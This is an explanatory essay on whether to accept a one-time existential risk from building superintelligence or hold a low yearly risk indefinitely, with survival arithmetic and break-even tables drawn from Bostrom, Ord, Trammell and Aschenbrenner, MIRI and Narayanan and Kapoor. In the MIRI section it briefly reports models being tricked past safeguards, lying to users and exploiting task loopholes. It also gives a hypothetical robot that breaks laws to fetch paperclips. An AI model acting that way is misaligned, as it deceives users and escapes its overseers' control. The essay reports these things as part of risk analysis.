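# Accepting a One-Time AI Risk to Reach Lasting Safety, or Holding a Low Yearly Risk Indefinitely

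## Yearly risks, one-time risks and how to compare them

Some researchers fear that building a superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every intellectual task) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some also hope that a superintelligence that does what people want would protect humanity from other existential catastrophes, such as a pandemic of engineered viruses. People who propose strategies for advanced AI disagree about how to weigh this danger against this benefit. Some would accept a high risk for a short time to reach a condition in which the risk stays close to zero. For instance, a government might build a superintelligence while still unsure whether it can control the system, then rely on it to guard against everything else. Others would keep the risk low every year, for instance through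 an international ban on the most capable systems, without counting on ever reaching that condition.

The gamble is accepting a one-time risk to reach lasting safety, and the hold is keeping a low yearly risk indefinitely. Let r be the one-time risk of existential catastrophe in the gamble, h the yearly risk under the hold, and T the horizon, the number of years over which we compare them. Statisticians call h a hazard rate, the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Surviving to year T means that no existential catastrophe has happened by then, so a permanent worldwide tyranny counts as a failure to survive even if everyone under it is alive. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives this example of "a world in chains" in an interview with Fitch about his book *The Precipice* (2020).

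In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient may live for several more months. The risk of a fatal heart attack is small on any single day, but it accumulates. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but the patient gains many years if it succeeds. Suppose the operation kills one patient in twenty and the untreated illness kills one in a hundred every month. The total risk of death is then about the same for both options after five months. A patient who cares only about being alive next month should therefore refuse the operation, while one who wants to be alive in a year should have it.

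Bostrom thinks no option with AI is free of risk, so he offers this picture in place of the popular comparison to Russian roulette, where a player who declines to pull the trigger is safe. Without superintelligence, people would keep dying of disease and old age, and they would still face an existential risk from other technologies, which he expects to grow. His calculations concern the life expectancy of people now alive, while the arithmetic below concerns humanity's survival. The choice has the same structure in both cases, but the answer can differ.

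The medical comparison is misleading in one respect. A surgeon can quote a death rate from past operations, but nobody has gone through a transition to superintelligence. Ord tells Fitch that for existential risks one has to reason from the best available evidence, without the hundreds of trials a scientist would normally want before estimating the probability of a rare outcome. So r and h are judgments, and careful people can differ widely on both.

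### State risk and transition risk

The illness and the operation stand for two kinds of danger that Bostrom had already separated in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from remaining in some condition, and a transition risk, which Bostrom called a step risk, comes from changing to a new one. Ord takes up the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits Bostrom with the idea, although the EA Forum also lists an earlier piece by Nick Beckstead, from July 2013, that mentions it.

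Asteroids are the entry's example of a state risk. As long as nobody can deflect them, the chance that one of a given size strikes the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one does by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. A transition risk does not build up over time. The risk of making a dangerous change, counting only the change itself, is about the same today as in ten years, unless people use those years to make it safer.

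Other things equal, one should leave a dangerous state as soon as possible, but there is no general reason to hurry or delay a dangerous transition, and the right pace depends on the case. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) models both kinds of risk economically. In its version of state risk, the hazard at any moment depends on the level of technology, for example on whether people know how to make nuclear weapons or deter their use, or how to make viruses or vaccines. Faster progress through a dangerous level therefore reduces the total risk by shortening the time spent there. In its version of transition risk, the hazard depends on how fast technology advances. If the hazard is exactly proportional to the speed, going twice as fast doubles the hazard and halves the time, so the total risk of getting from one level to the next does not change. If the hazard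 rises more steeply than the speed, because experiments run side by side are more dangerous than the same experiments run one after another, going faster increases the total risk. The usual claim that a transition risk does not depend on how long the transition takes describes the proportional case, so it is best read as an approximation.

In their model, the hazard from pure transition risk falls to zero once technology stops advancing. If all existential risk were of that kind, a hold that froze the dangerous technologies would not reduce the chance of survival, and nobody would have a reason to gamble. But if it were all state risk, freezing technology would mean staying in the dangerous condition permanently. The appeal of holding therefore depends heavily on how one divides the danger between the two kinds of risk.

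Existential risk is hard to divide into state risks and transition risks. The EA Forum entry argues that natural risks are mostly state risks, that human-made risks are mostly transition risks, and that human-made risks are much the larger share, so most existential risk must come from transitions. The second premise is questionable, since nuclear arsenals are human-made but pose a danger that continues year after year. AI involves both kinds of risk. Switching on the first superintelligence is a transition, while a world in which many groups could build a dangerous system, and must each be stopped, is a state. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online commentary on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the transition risk of AI itself.

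### How a yearly risk adds up

Under the hold, humanity has to get through each year in turn. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. For small h this is very nearly

survival to T = exp(−hT),

where exp is the exponential function. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a more general version, in which the hazard may change from year to year and one adds up the hazards of all the years before taking the exponential. With a constant hazard the sum is just h times T.

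The cumulative risk, the chance that the catastrophe has happened by the end of the period, is 1 − exp(−hT). The values below are for three yearly risks over three periods.

| Yearly risk h | after 10 years | after 100 years | after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |

The cumulative risk depends only on the product of h and T, which is why the same numbers recur along the diagonals. When the product is small, it is close to the cumulative risk, so 0.1% a year for ten years is about 1%. When the product is larger, it overestimates the risk. A risk of 1% a year for a hundred years gives a 63% chance of catastrophe rather than 100%, because a catastrophe can happen in the eightieth year only if none happened in the first seventy-nine. The average time until a catastrophe is 1/h, which is a thousand years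 at 0.1% a year, but the chance of lasting that long is only 37%.

Writers on existential risk often state their estimates per century. A per-century risk P converts to a yearly risk h = −ln(1 − P)/100, where ln is the natural logarithm. Ord's best-known estimate is a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century, or 0.18% a year. He discusses it in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he guessed that the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million a year.

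In the first of these conversions, Ord's 1 in 6 covers every source of danger, including AI that does not share human aims, and much of that danger is a transition risk. Spreading the figure evenly over a hundred years treats this one-time risk as a yearly one. The resulting 0.18% is an average over the century as Ord expects it to go, so it should not be used as the value of h in a world that had decided to hold.

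### Existential security

Taking a one-time risk makes sense only if it leads to something safer. Ord calls this safer condition existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security* (Aird 2020) collects the passages in which Ord explains the idea. Keeping the risk low is more demanding than getting it low.

Ord calculates that if humanity reduced existential risk to 1% per century and kept it there, it would last another hundred centuries on average, which is only 5% of the time it has survived so far. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on without end, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90.5%, because the risks add up to only 10% and exp(−0.1) is about 0.905. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the general rule that the chance of surviving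 forever is above zero only if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite number. A constant hazard, however small, adds up to infinity. Ord concludes that humanity has to treat risk as a budget for its whole future and leave some of it for later generations.

Aird points out that the yearly risk does not strictly need to fall, because the future may have an end. If the last stars die in a trillion years and the yearly risk stays at 1 in 100 trillion until then, the total risk is about 1%. What counts as secure therefore depends on how far ahead one looks. A yearly risk of 0.001% is secure enough over a century, when it adds up to 0.1%, but over a hundred thousand years it adds up to 63%. In the comparison below, the secure state is one in which the yearly risk, s, adds up to very little over the period considered.

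Ord expects humanity to reach this state mainly by changing its norms and institutions, so that later generations take new risks seriously from the start. He does not present it as the result of a single gamble with AI. He also thinks the number of dangerous technologies left to discover may be limited. Ord describes the precipice to Fitch as a narrow ledge that humanity has to walk along, with a drop on one side, and he does not think one can just step back from it. This picture fits the time-of-perils hypothesis, according to which existential risk is high now and will soon fall to a very low level for good. Anyone who expects a gamble to end the danger has to believe some version of this hypothesis. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think there are good reasons to believe it, but they remark that its supporters have defended it surprisingly little given its importance.

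### The break-even horizon

Take the case that is kindest to the gamble. Everyone who survives it reaches a secure state, and the yearly risk there is zero. The chance of surviving to year T is then 1 − r, and it stays the same however large T is. Under the hold the chance is exp(−hT), and it shrinks every year. The gamble gives the better chance of survival whenever 1 − r is larger than exp(−hT), which is the same as saying

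r < 1 − exp(−hT).

The right-hand side is the cumulative risk of the hold, so the table above also lists the highest one-time risks worth taking for the sake of survival. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, someone who looks a century ahead should accept any one-time risk below 9.5%, and someone who looks a thousand years ahead should accept any below 63%. Someone who looks only thirty years ahead should refuse any above 3%.

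One can also fix r and h and ask at which horizon the two options come out equal. This is the break-even horizon, and it is

T = −ln(1 − r)/h.

Bostrom reports that opponents of rapid AI development ask whether it would not be wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation. A gamble with that one-time risk (r = 10%) breaks even with a hold at a yearly risk of h = 0.1% after about 105 years. After one year, the chance of survival is 90% with the gamble and 99.9% with the hold. After fifty years the hold is still ahead, at 95.1%, but after three hundred years it has fallen to 74%, while the gamble is still at 90%.

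The break-even horizon changes greatly if the yearly risk is different or the gamble is larger or smaller than 10%. The table gives the horizon in years.

| One-time risk r | h = 0.01% | h = 0.1% | h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 1,054 | 105 | 10.5 |
| 50% | 6,931 | 693 | 69 |
| 90% | 23,026 | 2,303 | 230 |

For small gambles, the horizon is about r divided by h. An error in h matters as much as an error in r, and h is probably harder to estimate when it is small. Two people who agree completely about the dangers of building a superintelligence could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a 10% gamble. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 1% should take the gamble for the sake of people already in middle age, while someone who puts the yearly risk at 0.01% should take the gamble only if they care about the world a thousand years from now.

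A gamble and a hold can both be described as a hazard over time. A 10% risk spread over two years is a hazard of about 5.3% a year for two years and nothing afterwards. On a graph with time along the bottom and the hazard up the side, the gamble is a tall, narrow block and the hold is a low strip that continues to the right. The options break even when the strip has the same area as the block.

### Why any gamble wins in the end

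If the yearly risk h is constant and above zero, the chance of surviving under the hold goes to zero as T grows, while the gamble's chance stays at 1 − r. With no limit on T, every gamble with some chance of full success therefore beats the hold. A gamble that kills everyone 99 times out of 100 offers better odds of survival than a hold at 0.1% a year once T passes about 4,600 years. If the hold carries only natural risk, which Ord puts at one in a million a year, the same gamble offers better odds after about 4.6 million years, and some mammal species have lasted that long.

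Few people would act on this. The 99% gamble is no better after 4,600 years than at the start. It wins because the rule leaves out the thousands of years that people would have lived under the hold, and because the hold is assumed to continue forever at the same risk without anybody learning anything.

The second of these suppositions, a constant hazard, matters most. Under Ord's falling hazard, which starts at 1% per century and drops by a tenth each century, holding gives about a 90.5% chance of surviving for ever. The 10% gamble gives a 90% chance, so it is worse at every horizon. A slightly higher starting risk would reverse the result, so the example is no argument for holding. It does show that an endless horizon need not favour the gamble if the yearly risk falls. The case for the gamble also compares gambling at some point with never gambling, so it gives no reason to gamble today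 if next year's gamble would be safer.

### What the formula takes for granted

The break-even formula holds under a set of assumptions, and the sections that follow relax them in turn.

This comparison assumes that h is known and constant, and that people can keep up the hold for as long as they like. Nobody knows h to within a factor of ten. It may also grow at some rate g every year as AI becomes cheaper and more people can build dangerous systems, or shrink as institutions improve. And a ban may collapse after ten years, so that the world runs the yearly risk for a decade and then the one-time risk as well.

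It assumes r is the same whenever one gambles. But a patient who expects a better surgeon next spring has a reason to wait even if the operation is worth having now, and researchers who are making steady progress on AI safety have a similar reason to wait.

It also assumes that a secure state exists and that if humanity survives the one-time risk, it will reach that state. Let q be the probability of reaching it, given survival. If q is below 1, humanity may take the one-time risk and end up in a partial exit, where it still faces a yearly risk f.

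The simple comparison counts only whether humanity survives to year T, not the years lived before then. Holding gives a higher chance of survival than the gamble in every year before the break-even horizon, so by that date it has given humanity more expected years of life. With a 10% gamble and a 0.1% yearly risk, someone who wants to maximise humanity's expected years of survival up to T should prefer the gamble only if T is above about 215 years, roughly twice the break-even horizon. A discount rate d, which gives less weight to later years, makes the required horizon longer still, as does an aversion to risking everything at once.

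The formula also models a single decision-maker who chooses for everyone. Several companies and governments could build advanced AI, and if any one of them gambles, the others are exposed to r even if they chose to hold.

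## The case for accepting the one-time risk

People who would accept the one-time risk argue that both courses are risky, and that the hold is the more dangerous one once we count everything that can go wrong while humanity waits, including the dangers of anything new that people may invent.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls out of an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than care. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

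His main example is a history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the imagined history, physics students would work out the method sooner or later, so no government could keep it secret. The authorities would try to confiscate glass and batteries, but extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would still destroy many cities. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know how hard a bomb would be to make.

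Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make civilisation's devastation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone abhors, countries cannot reliably cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He thinks we live in this condition now.

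If the hypothesis is true, the yearly risk under the hold may look low for a long time and then rise sharply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 0.5% chance each year of drawing a black ball, and that once they have drawn it the chance of catastrophe is 5% a year. After ten years the cumulative risk is only about 1%. At that rate, the risk over a century would be about 10%, but it is actually 33%, because the chance that people have drawn a black ball grows every year, to about 39% by the end of the century, and once they have drawn one they usually have decades to misuse it.

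In 2019, Bostrom's remedy for inventions that could destroy civilization was far stronger preventive policing and global governance. For some of these inventions, this would mean real-time surveillance of the whole world, possibly set up before the invention exists. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence that does what people want could help governments avoid war and counter new biological weapons. Someone who thinks worldwide surveillance is unattainable, or would hate to live under it, may therefore see accepting the one-time AI risk as the best remaining option.

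The hypothesis supports the gamble less firmly than it may seem to. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His threshold for devastation is also well below existential catastrophe, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. A world could be vulnerable in this sense and still have a low h. A vulnerability can also end if someone develops an affordable defence. Superintelligence is itself an invention, so it might be the black ball.

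### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

An individual's yearly risk of dying is undisputed and much higher than any plausible yearly risk of human extinction. Bostrom bases the simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on this risk. He is replying in part to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers who want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

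Bostrom's model has two options: launching a superintelligence immediately or never launching one. Without a launch, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). If a launch succeeds, he assumes that new medicine holds everyone's risk of dying at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. At 0.07%, people live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. The launch fails with probability r, in which case everyone dies at once.

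Launching gives the longer life expectancy if

(1 − r) × 1,400 > 40.

The launch increases the average number of years people have left if 1,400(1 − r) > 40, where r is the one-time risk, so r must be below about 97%. With a risk of 10%, people live an average of 1,260 more years after the launch. With a risk of 97%, they live an average of 42 more, which is two more than they would without it.

The general version of the model also lets life become better or worse. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. At a constant yearly risk m, a person lives another 1/m years on average. Let u₀ and u₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. The launch gives people more life, adjusted for quality, if

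(1 − r) × u₁/m₁ > u₀/m₀,

which is the same as

r < 1 − (u₀ × m₁)/(u₁ × m₀).

Bostrom also considers a much less successful launch, after which people live another 60 years instead of 40, perhaps because ageing proves hard to treat. The table shows the highest one-time risk, calculated with his formula, that still leaves people better off on average.

| Quality of life after a successful launch | 1,400 years left | 60 years left |
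|---|---|---|
| half as good as now | 94.3% | none |
| the same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The threshold depends mainly on what people gain if the launch succeeds. If ordinary medicine raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 100, people should still accept a risk of up to 93% for 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only twenty years of life no better than today's, the threshold would fall to 33%. Disputing the 40-year estimate therefore does little to lower the 97% figure. The weakest premise is that a superintelligence that does not kill everyone would cure ageing soon enough for people now alive.

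The model also compares averages, and at high values of r the average is far from the usual outcome. At a 97% risk, a person has a 3% chance of living about 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying immediately. Many people would refuse that bet even though its average is higher. The 97% figure is the risk at which the average gain disappears. One can agree with the calculation and still think a sensible person would accept only a much lower risk.

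Bostrom treats this model as a starting point. It leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk might be lower. When he adds that option, he usually finds that a delay of some years is best. The model also counts only people who are alive now. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, he wrote that he would not call this the correct moral view or the one he holds all things considered, and that it may be one part of a more complex view. Critics there replied that people now alive also care whether humanity has a future.

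### Passing quickly through dangerous levels of technology

In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who want civilisation to last should usually want technology in general to advance faster, even if each new stage is more dangerous than the last. Their argument does not rely on the shortness of individual lives, as no argument about humanity's survival can.

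In their simplest model, technology has a level, A, which rises without limit. The yearly risk depends only on the level reached and is always above zero. Let the total hazard be the sum of the yearly risks of all future years, so that the chance of surviving forever is exp(−total hazard). Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up these risks by level of technology instead of by year. Progress passes each level once, so each level contributes its yearly risk multiplied by the time that people spend there. If v(A) is the speed of progress at level A, then

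total hazard = ∫ h dt = ∫ h(A)/v(A) dA.

Since v(A) is in the denominator and h(A) does not depend on it, greater speed at any level makes the total smaller.

For example, suppose there are four levels, and the yearly risk is 0.1% at the first, rises to 1% at the third, and falls to zero after the fourth. On the slow course people spend 20 years at each level, and on the fast course they spend 10.

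| Level | Yearly risk | Hazard, slow course | Hazard, fast course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 1% | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 4% | 2% |
| Total hazard | | 36% | 18% |
| Chance of catastrophe | | 30% | 16% |

People on the fast course would have good reason to feel that progress was endangering them. In year 25 they face a risk of 1% a year, compared with 0.5% on the slow course. Cumulative risk is higher on the fast course from year 10 to year 46. After that it stays lower, because by year 40 the fast course has passed the dangerous levels, while the slow course has just entered the worst of them. Like the gamble, the fast course makes the near future more dangerous and has a break-even horizon, here 46 years.

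The gamble is the extreme case of a fast course. If people could jump over all four levels at once, they would avoid the entire 36% hazard. A superintelligence that quickly developed defences against everything else might come close to such a jump, but it would carry the one-time risk r. The jump improves the chance of survival if r is below 30%, the cumulative risk of the levels it skips.

Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because the yearly risk then stays constant and accumulates indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the first dangerous biotechnology again. If this happened often enough, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

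Faster progress reduces the total hazard only if people keep the gains. If technology jumps ahead for a few years and then falls back to its old path, people have spent time at a more dangerous level without spending less time at any other, so the total hazard goes up.

The model also gives no reason to expect the yearly risk ever to fall. Unless it falls towards zero fast enough for the sum of all future yearly risks to be finite, catastrophe is eventually certain at any steady speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that a temporary acceleration cannot then raise the probability of catastrophe, which is already 100%. A permanent acceleration might lower it. For instance, if the yearly risk is proportional to 1/A, where A is the level of technology, the sum is infinite when A grows by the same amount every year but finite when A grows with the square of time.

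Even if catastrophe is certain, people can lose by hurrying. It may be a long way off, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster progress can bring it closer. Stopping at a level of technology with a very low yearly risk could give civilisation a very long expected life, which it would lose by moving on to permanently more dangerous levels. They also concede that, if technology has so far made the world more dangerous, the simple model's case for speeding up relies on the "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. Their main reason for expecting a reversal is that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety, an argument they develop in a separate model.

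They state another limit that matters more for AI. The result applies only if every technology and institution that affects the risk speeds up together. In their example of how it can fail, the yearly risk is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a factor for protection. The protective factor falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is the time in years, and nobody can speed it up. If dangerous technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the risks of all future years add up to a finite number and humanity may survive forever. If acceleration makes it grow like (1 + t) to the power 1.5 instead, the risks add up to infinity and catastrophe is certain.

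Building a superintelligence as soon as possible might be such an unbalanced acceleration, because it would bring one technology forward without speeding up laws, international agreements or methods for controlling AI. A supporter of the gamble can reply that a superintelligence would speed up this protective work as well. But it could do so only after launch, when the world had already taken the one-time risk.

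### When the danger lies in the change itself

All of this concerns state risk, but much of the danger from superintelligence is transition risk. For that kind of risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, v^ζ, where the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how steeply the danger rises with speed. Crossing a given stretch of technology takes a time proportional to 1/v, so the total hazard of crossing it is proportional to

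v^ζ × 1/v = v^(ζ − 1).

Going faster lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, makes no difference if ζ is exactly 1, and raises the total risk if ζ is above 1. The table shows the effect of doubling the speed of a transition that has a one-time risk of 10%.

| Exponent ζ | Total hazard changes by a factor of | One-time risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no effect of speed on yearly risk) | 0.5 | 5.1% |
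| 0.5 | 0.71 | 7.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 13.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 19% |

Nobody has measured ζ for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the economist Charles Jones implicitly sets it to 1 in his models of risky technology, where each advance carries the same risk at any speed, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. They also describe how moving faster can make safety cheaper. Monitoring sewage for new diseases protects against every biological experiment under way, so it costs no more for ten experiments at once than for one. Protective equipment doesn't get cheaper in this way, because every laboratory needs its own.

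There is reason to think that ζ is above 1 for superintelligence, because a company that trains a much stronger system every few months has less time to study each one before it builds the next. If ζ is above 1, the transition risk grows without limit as speed increases, so jumping over the dangerous levels is no longer attractive. Hurrying through the transition therefore makes sense only if ζ is 1 or less, or if the state risk is large enough to outweigh the extra danger.

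Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if all the danger is transition risk, a complete stop is the safest course, even when ζ is 1 and slowing down is useless. A slower advance still passes through every level, while a halt avoids the risk of reaching the later ones.

Moving slowly can also prolong a danger that AI itself has created. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyses the regulation of a company that runs one powerful system while developing a stronger one. The system in use is a state risk, because it might act against its developers' intentions in any month, and training the stronger one is a transition risk. If the company spreads the same gains over more months, it adds months of danger from the systems in use without making the advances any safer. A pause removes the danger of advancing only while it lasts, and the existing systems stay in use throughout.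 Gan does not conclude that companies should hurry, because in the paper's model they can use extra time for safety research that makes every later system less dangerous.

The world contains both kinds of risk, and the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* addresses the combination. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that earlier studies treated stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of progress that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. *Strategy* (2026), a post on the business blog 2PM, quotes a passage from the revision saying that transition risk can make this rate finite, but that the rate remains positive as long as any state risk exists. 2PM concludes that people should always respond to danger by going faster.

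Slowing down reduces total risk only up to a point. Suppose that state risk is 0.1% a year, and that transition risk is 0.4% a year at today's speed and rises with the square of the speed (ζ = 2). A year's progress at today's speed then carries a total hazard of 0.5%. At half the speed, the same progress takes two years. State risk adds up to 0.2% over that time, and transition risk, now 0.1% a year, also adds up to 0.2%, for a total of 0.4%. At a quarter of today's speed the total is back at 0.5%, and at a tenth it is 1.04%. In this example, the safest speed is half of today's, so people should slow down but not stop.

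With a smaller state risk, the safest speed is even lower. If the only state risk were the natural one, which Ord puts at one in a million a year, progress that now takes one year would take about 63 years at the safest speed. That speed is above zero, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner say it must be, but a government that enforced it would in practice be holding a low yearly risk instead of accepting the one-time risk.

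## The case for holding the risk low indefinitely

People who want to hold the risk low disagree about superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think companies could build a superintelligence with current techniques and that it would almost certainly kill everyone, so they want governments to ban it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and want societies to handle its dangers as they do those of other technologies.

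### Forbidding the dangerous step

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods and understanding would lead to human extinction. In a MIRI report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain why they expect engineers to fail to make such a system safe. Engineers run an automated training process that sets hundreds of billions of numbers inside an AI system, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can adjust these numbers by hand to give it a particular goal. Companies have not solved far easier problems either. In 2025, users could still trick the leading models into giving answers that developers had tried to prevent, and some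 models lied to users or exploited loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

They offer these points as intuitions, not a full defence. The faults of present models are good evidence that training often fails to produce the behaviour developers want, but we cannot infer from them whether r is 95% or 30%. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement describes catastrophe only as "the most likely outcome" of building a superintelligence with present methods, which would fit an r of 55% as well as 95%.

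If r is 95% and the yearly risk under the hold is 0.1%, the break-even horizon is

T = −ln(1 − 0.95)/0.001 ≈ 3,000 years.

With a yearly risk of 1%, the gamble still takes 300 years to break even. For it to break even within thirty years, the yearly risk of holding would have to be about 10%, and at that rate humanity would probably not last seven years. So anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the one-time risk r can be badly wrong about the yearly risk h and still be right to refuse the gamble.

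This result concerns humanity's survival. Bostrom counts only the years left to people now alive, and by that measure a 95% risk is still just worth taking, since it lies below his threshold of about 97%. Above that threshold, both calculations favour refusing. Bostrom also finds that people who can choose the launch date should never launch if the initial risk is extreme and safety research makes almost no progress. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares partly about how high r is and how quickly research can lower it.

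Scher and colleagues think a ban is justified even if extinction from AI is far from certain. They report that many experts put the chance at around 10%, and they consider even that unacceptable. They note that governments take strict precautions, for example in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. But when a regulator refuses to license a dangerous reactor, people can usually get their electricity more safely from another source. If Bostrom is right that humanity has no such safe alternative, whether to refuse a 10% gamble depends on h and on how far ahead one looks.

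### What a ban would involve

Yudkowsky and Soares have published an example of the ban they want, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on their book's website. They call it an illustration because they are not experts in international law. Its first article, which appears in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), prohibits countries from developing superintelligence "by any means".

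Scher and colleagues work out a similar agreement in more detail. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and monitors runs above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100 AI chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also stop research on better training algorithms, because these would let people build stronger systems within the computing limit. People could keep using existing AI.

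A ban of this kind removes the transition risk of building a superintelligence for as long as it works. Pandemics, wars and existing AI systems still contribute to h, although Scher and colleagues expect a halt to reduce some of these dangers too, such as the misuse of more powerful AI. They admit that the agreement might fail, for instance if a state builds a superintelligence in secret, so h also includes the yearly chance of failure.

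The ban has no end date, but its supporters do not seem to want it to last forever, and they would consider building superintelligence if the risk were much lower. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building a superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Scher and colleagues describe a halt that could last decades. They suggest that governments might lift it once researchers have spent many years successfully solving alignment problems (the problems of making AI pursue the goals people intend), experts agree that the methods work, and a single project can proceed cautiously under worldwide monitoring.

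Even if r is close to 1, it does not follow that governments should sign a treaty now. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, that decision needs two further claims, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend far less fully: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it immediately. Scher and colleagues argue for haste because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, and once a company has trained a dangerous one, governments would have to control its use as well as any further training. They add that waiting would let chips spread to more places. In 2025 they conceded that governments lacked the political will, but the idea now has some support in the US Congress. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published by Common Dreams, quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari,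 who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

### No launch and no exit

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the opposite view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will take decades to unfold because people must first turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work around them. "Normal" does not mean unimportant here, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Electricity, for example, did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

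If this is right, humanity will never face a single launch with a one-time risk r. Organisations will hand tasks to AI gradually, and a system will have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make serious decisions. In *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they add that an AI able to improve its own design would still face these checks, because the main limits on its power lie outside the system.

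Their view also contains no secure state for a gamble to reach. They write "We do not know" about what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe, and compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could not have predicted computers. If there is no secure state, and the yearly risk after a gamble is the same as before, then gambling gives a chance of surviving to year T of (1 − r) × exp(−hT). This is lower than the hold's exp(−hT) at every horizon, however small r is.

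Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate h, the yearly risk. They reject numerical estimates of AI risk because nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model from which to calculate them. If lasting safety cannot be reached, humanity should not accept a one-time risk to reach it, but the yearly risk of carrying on could still be high.

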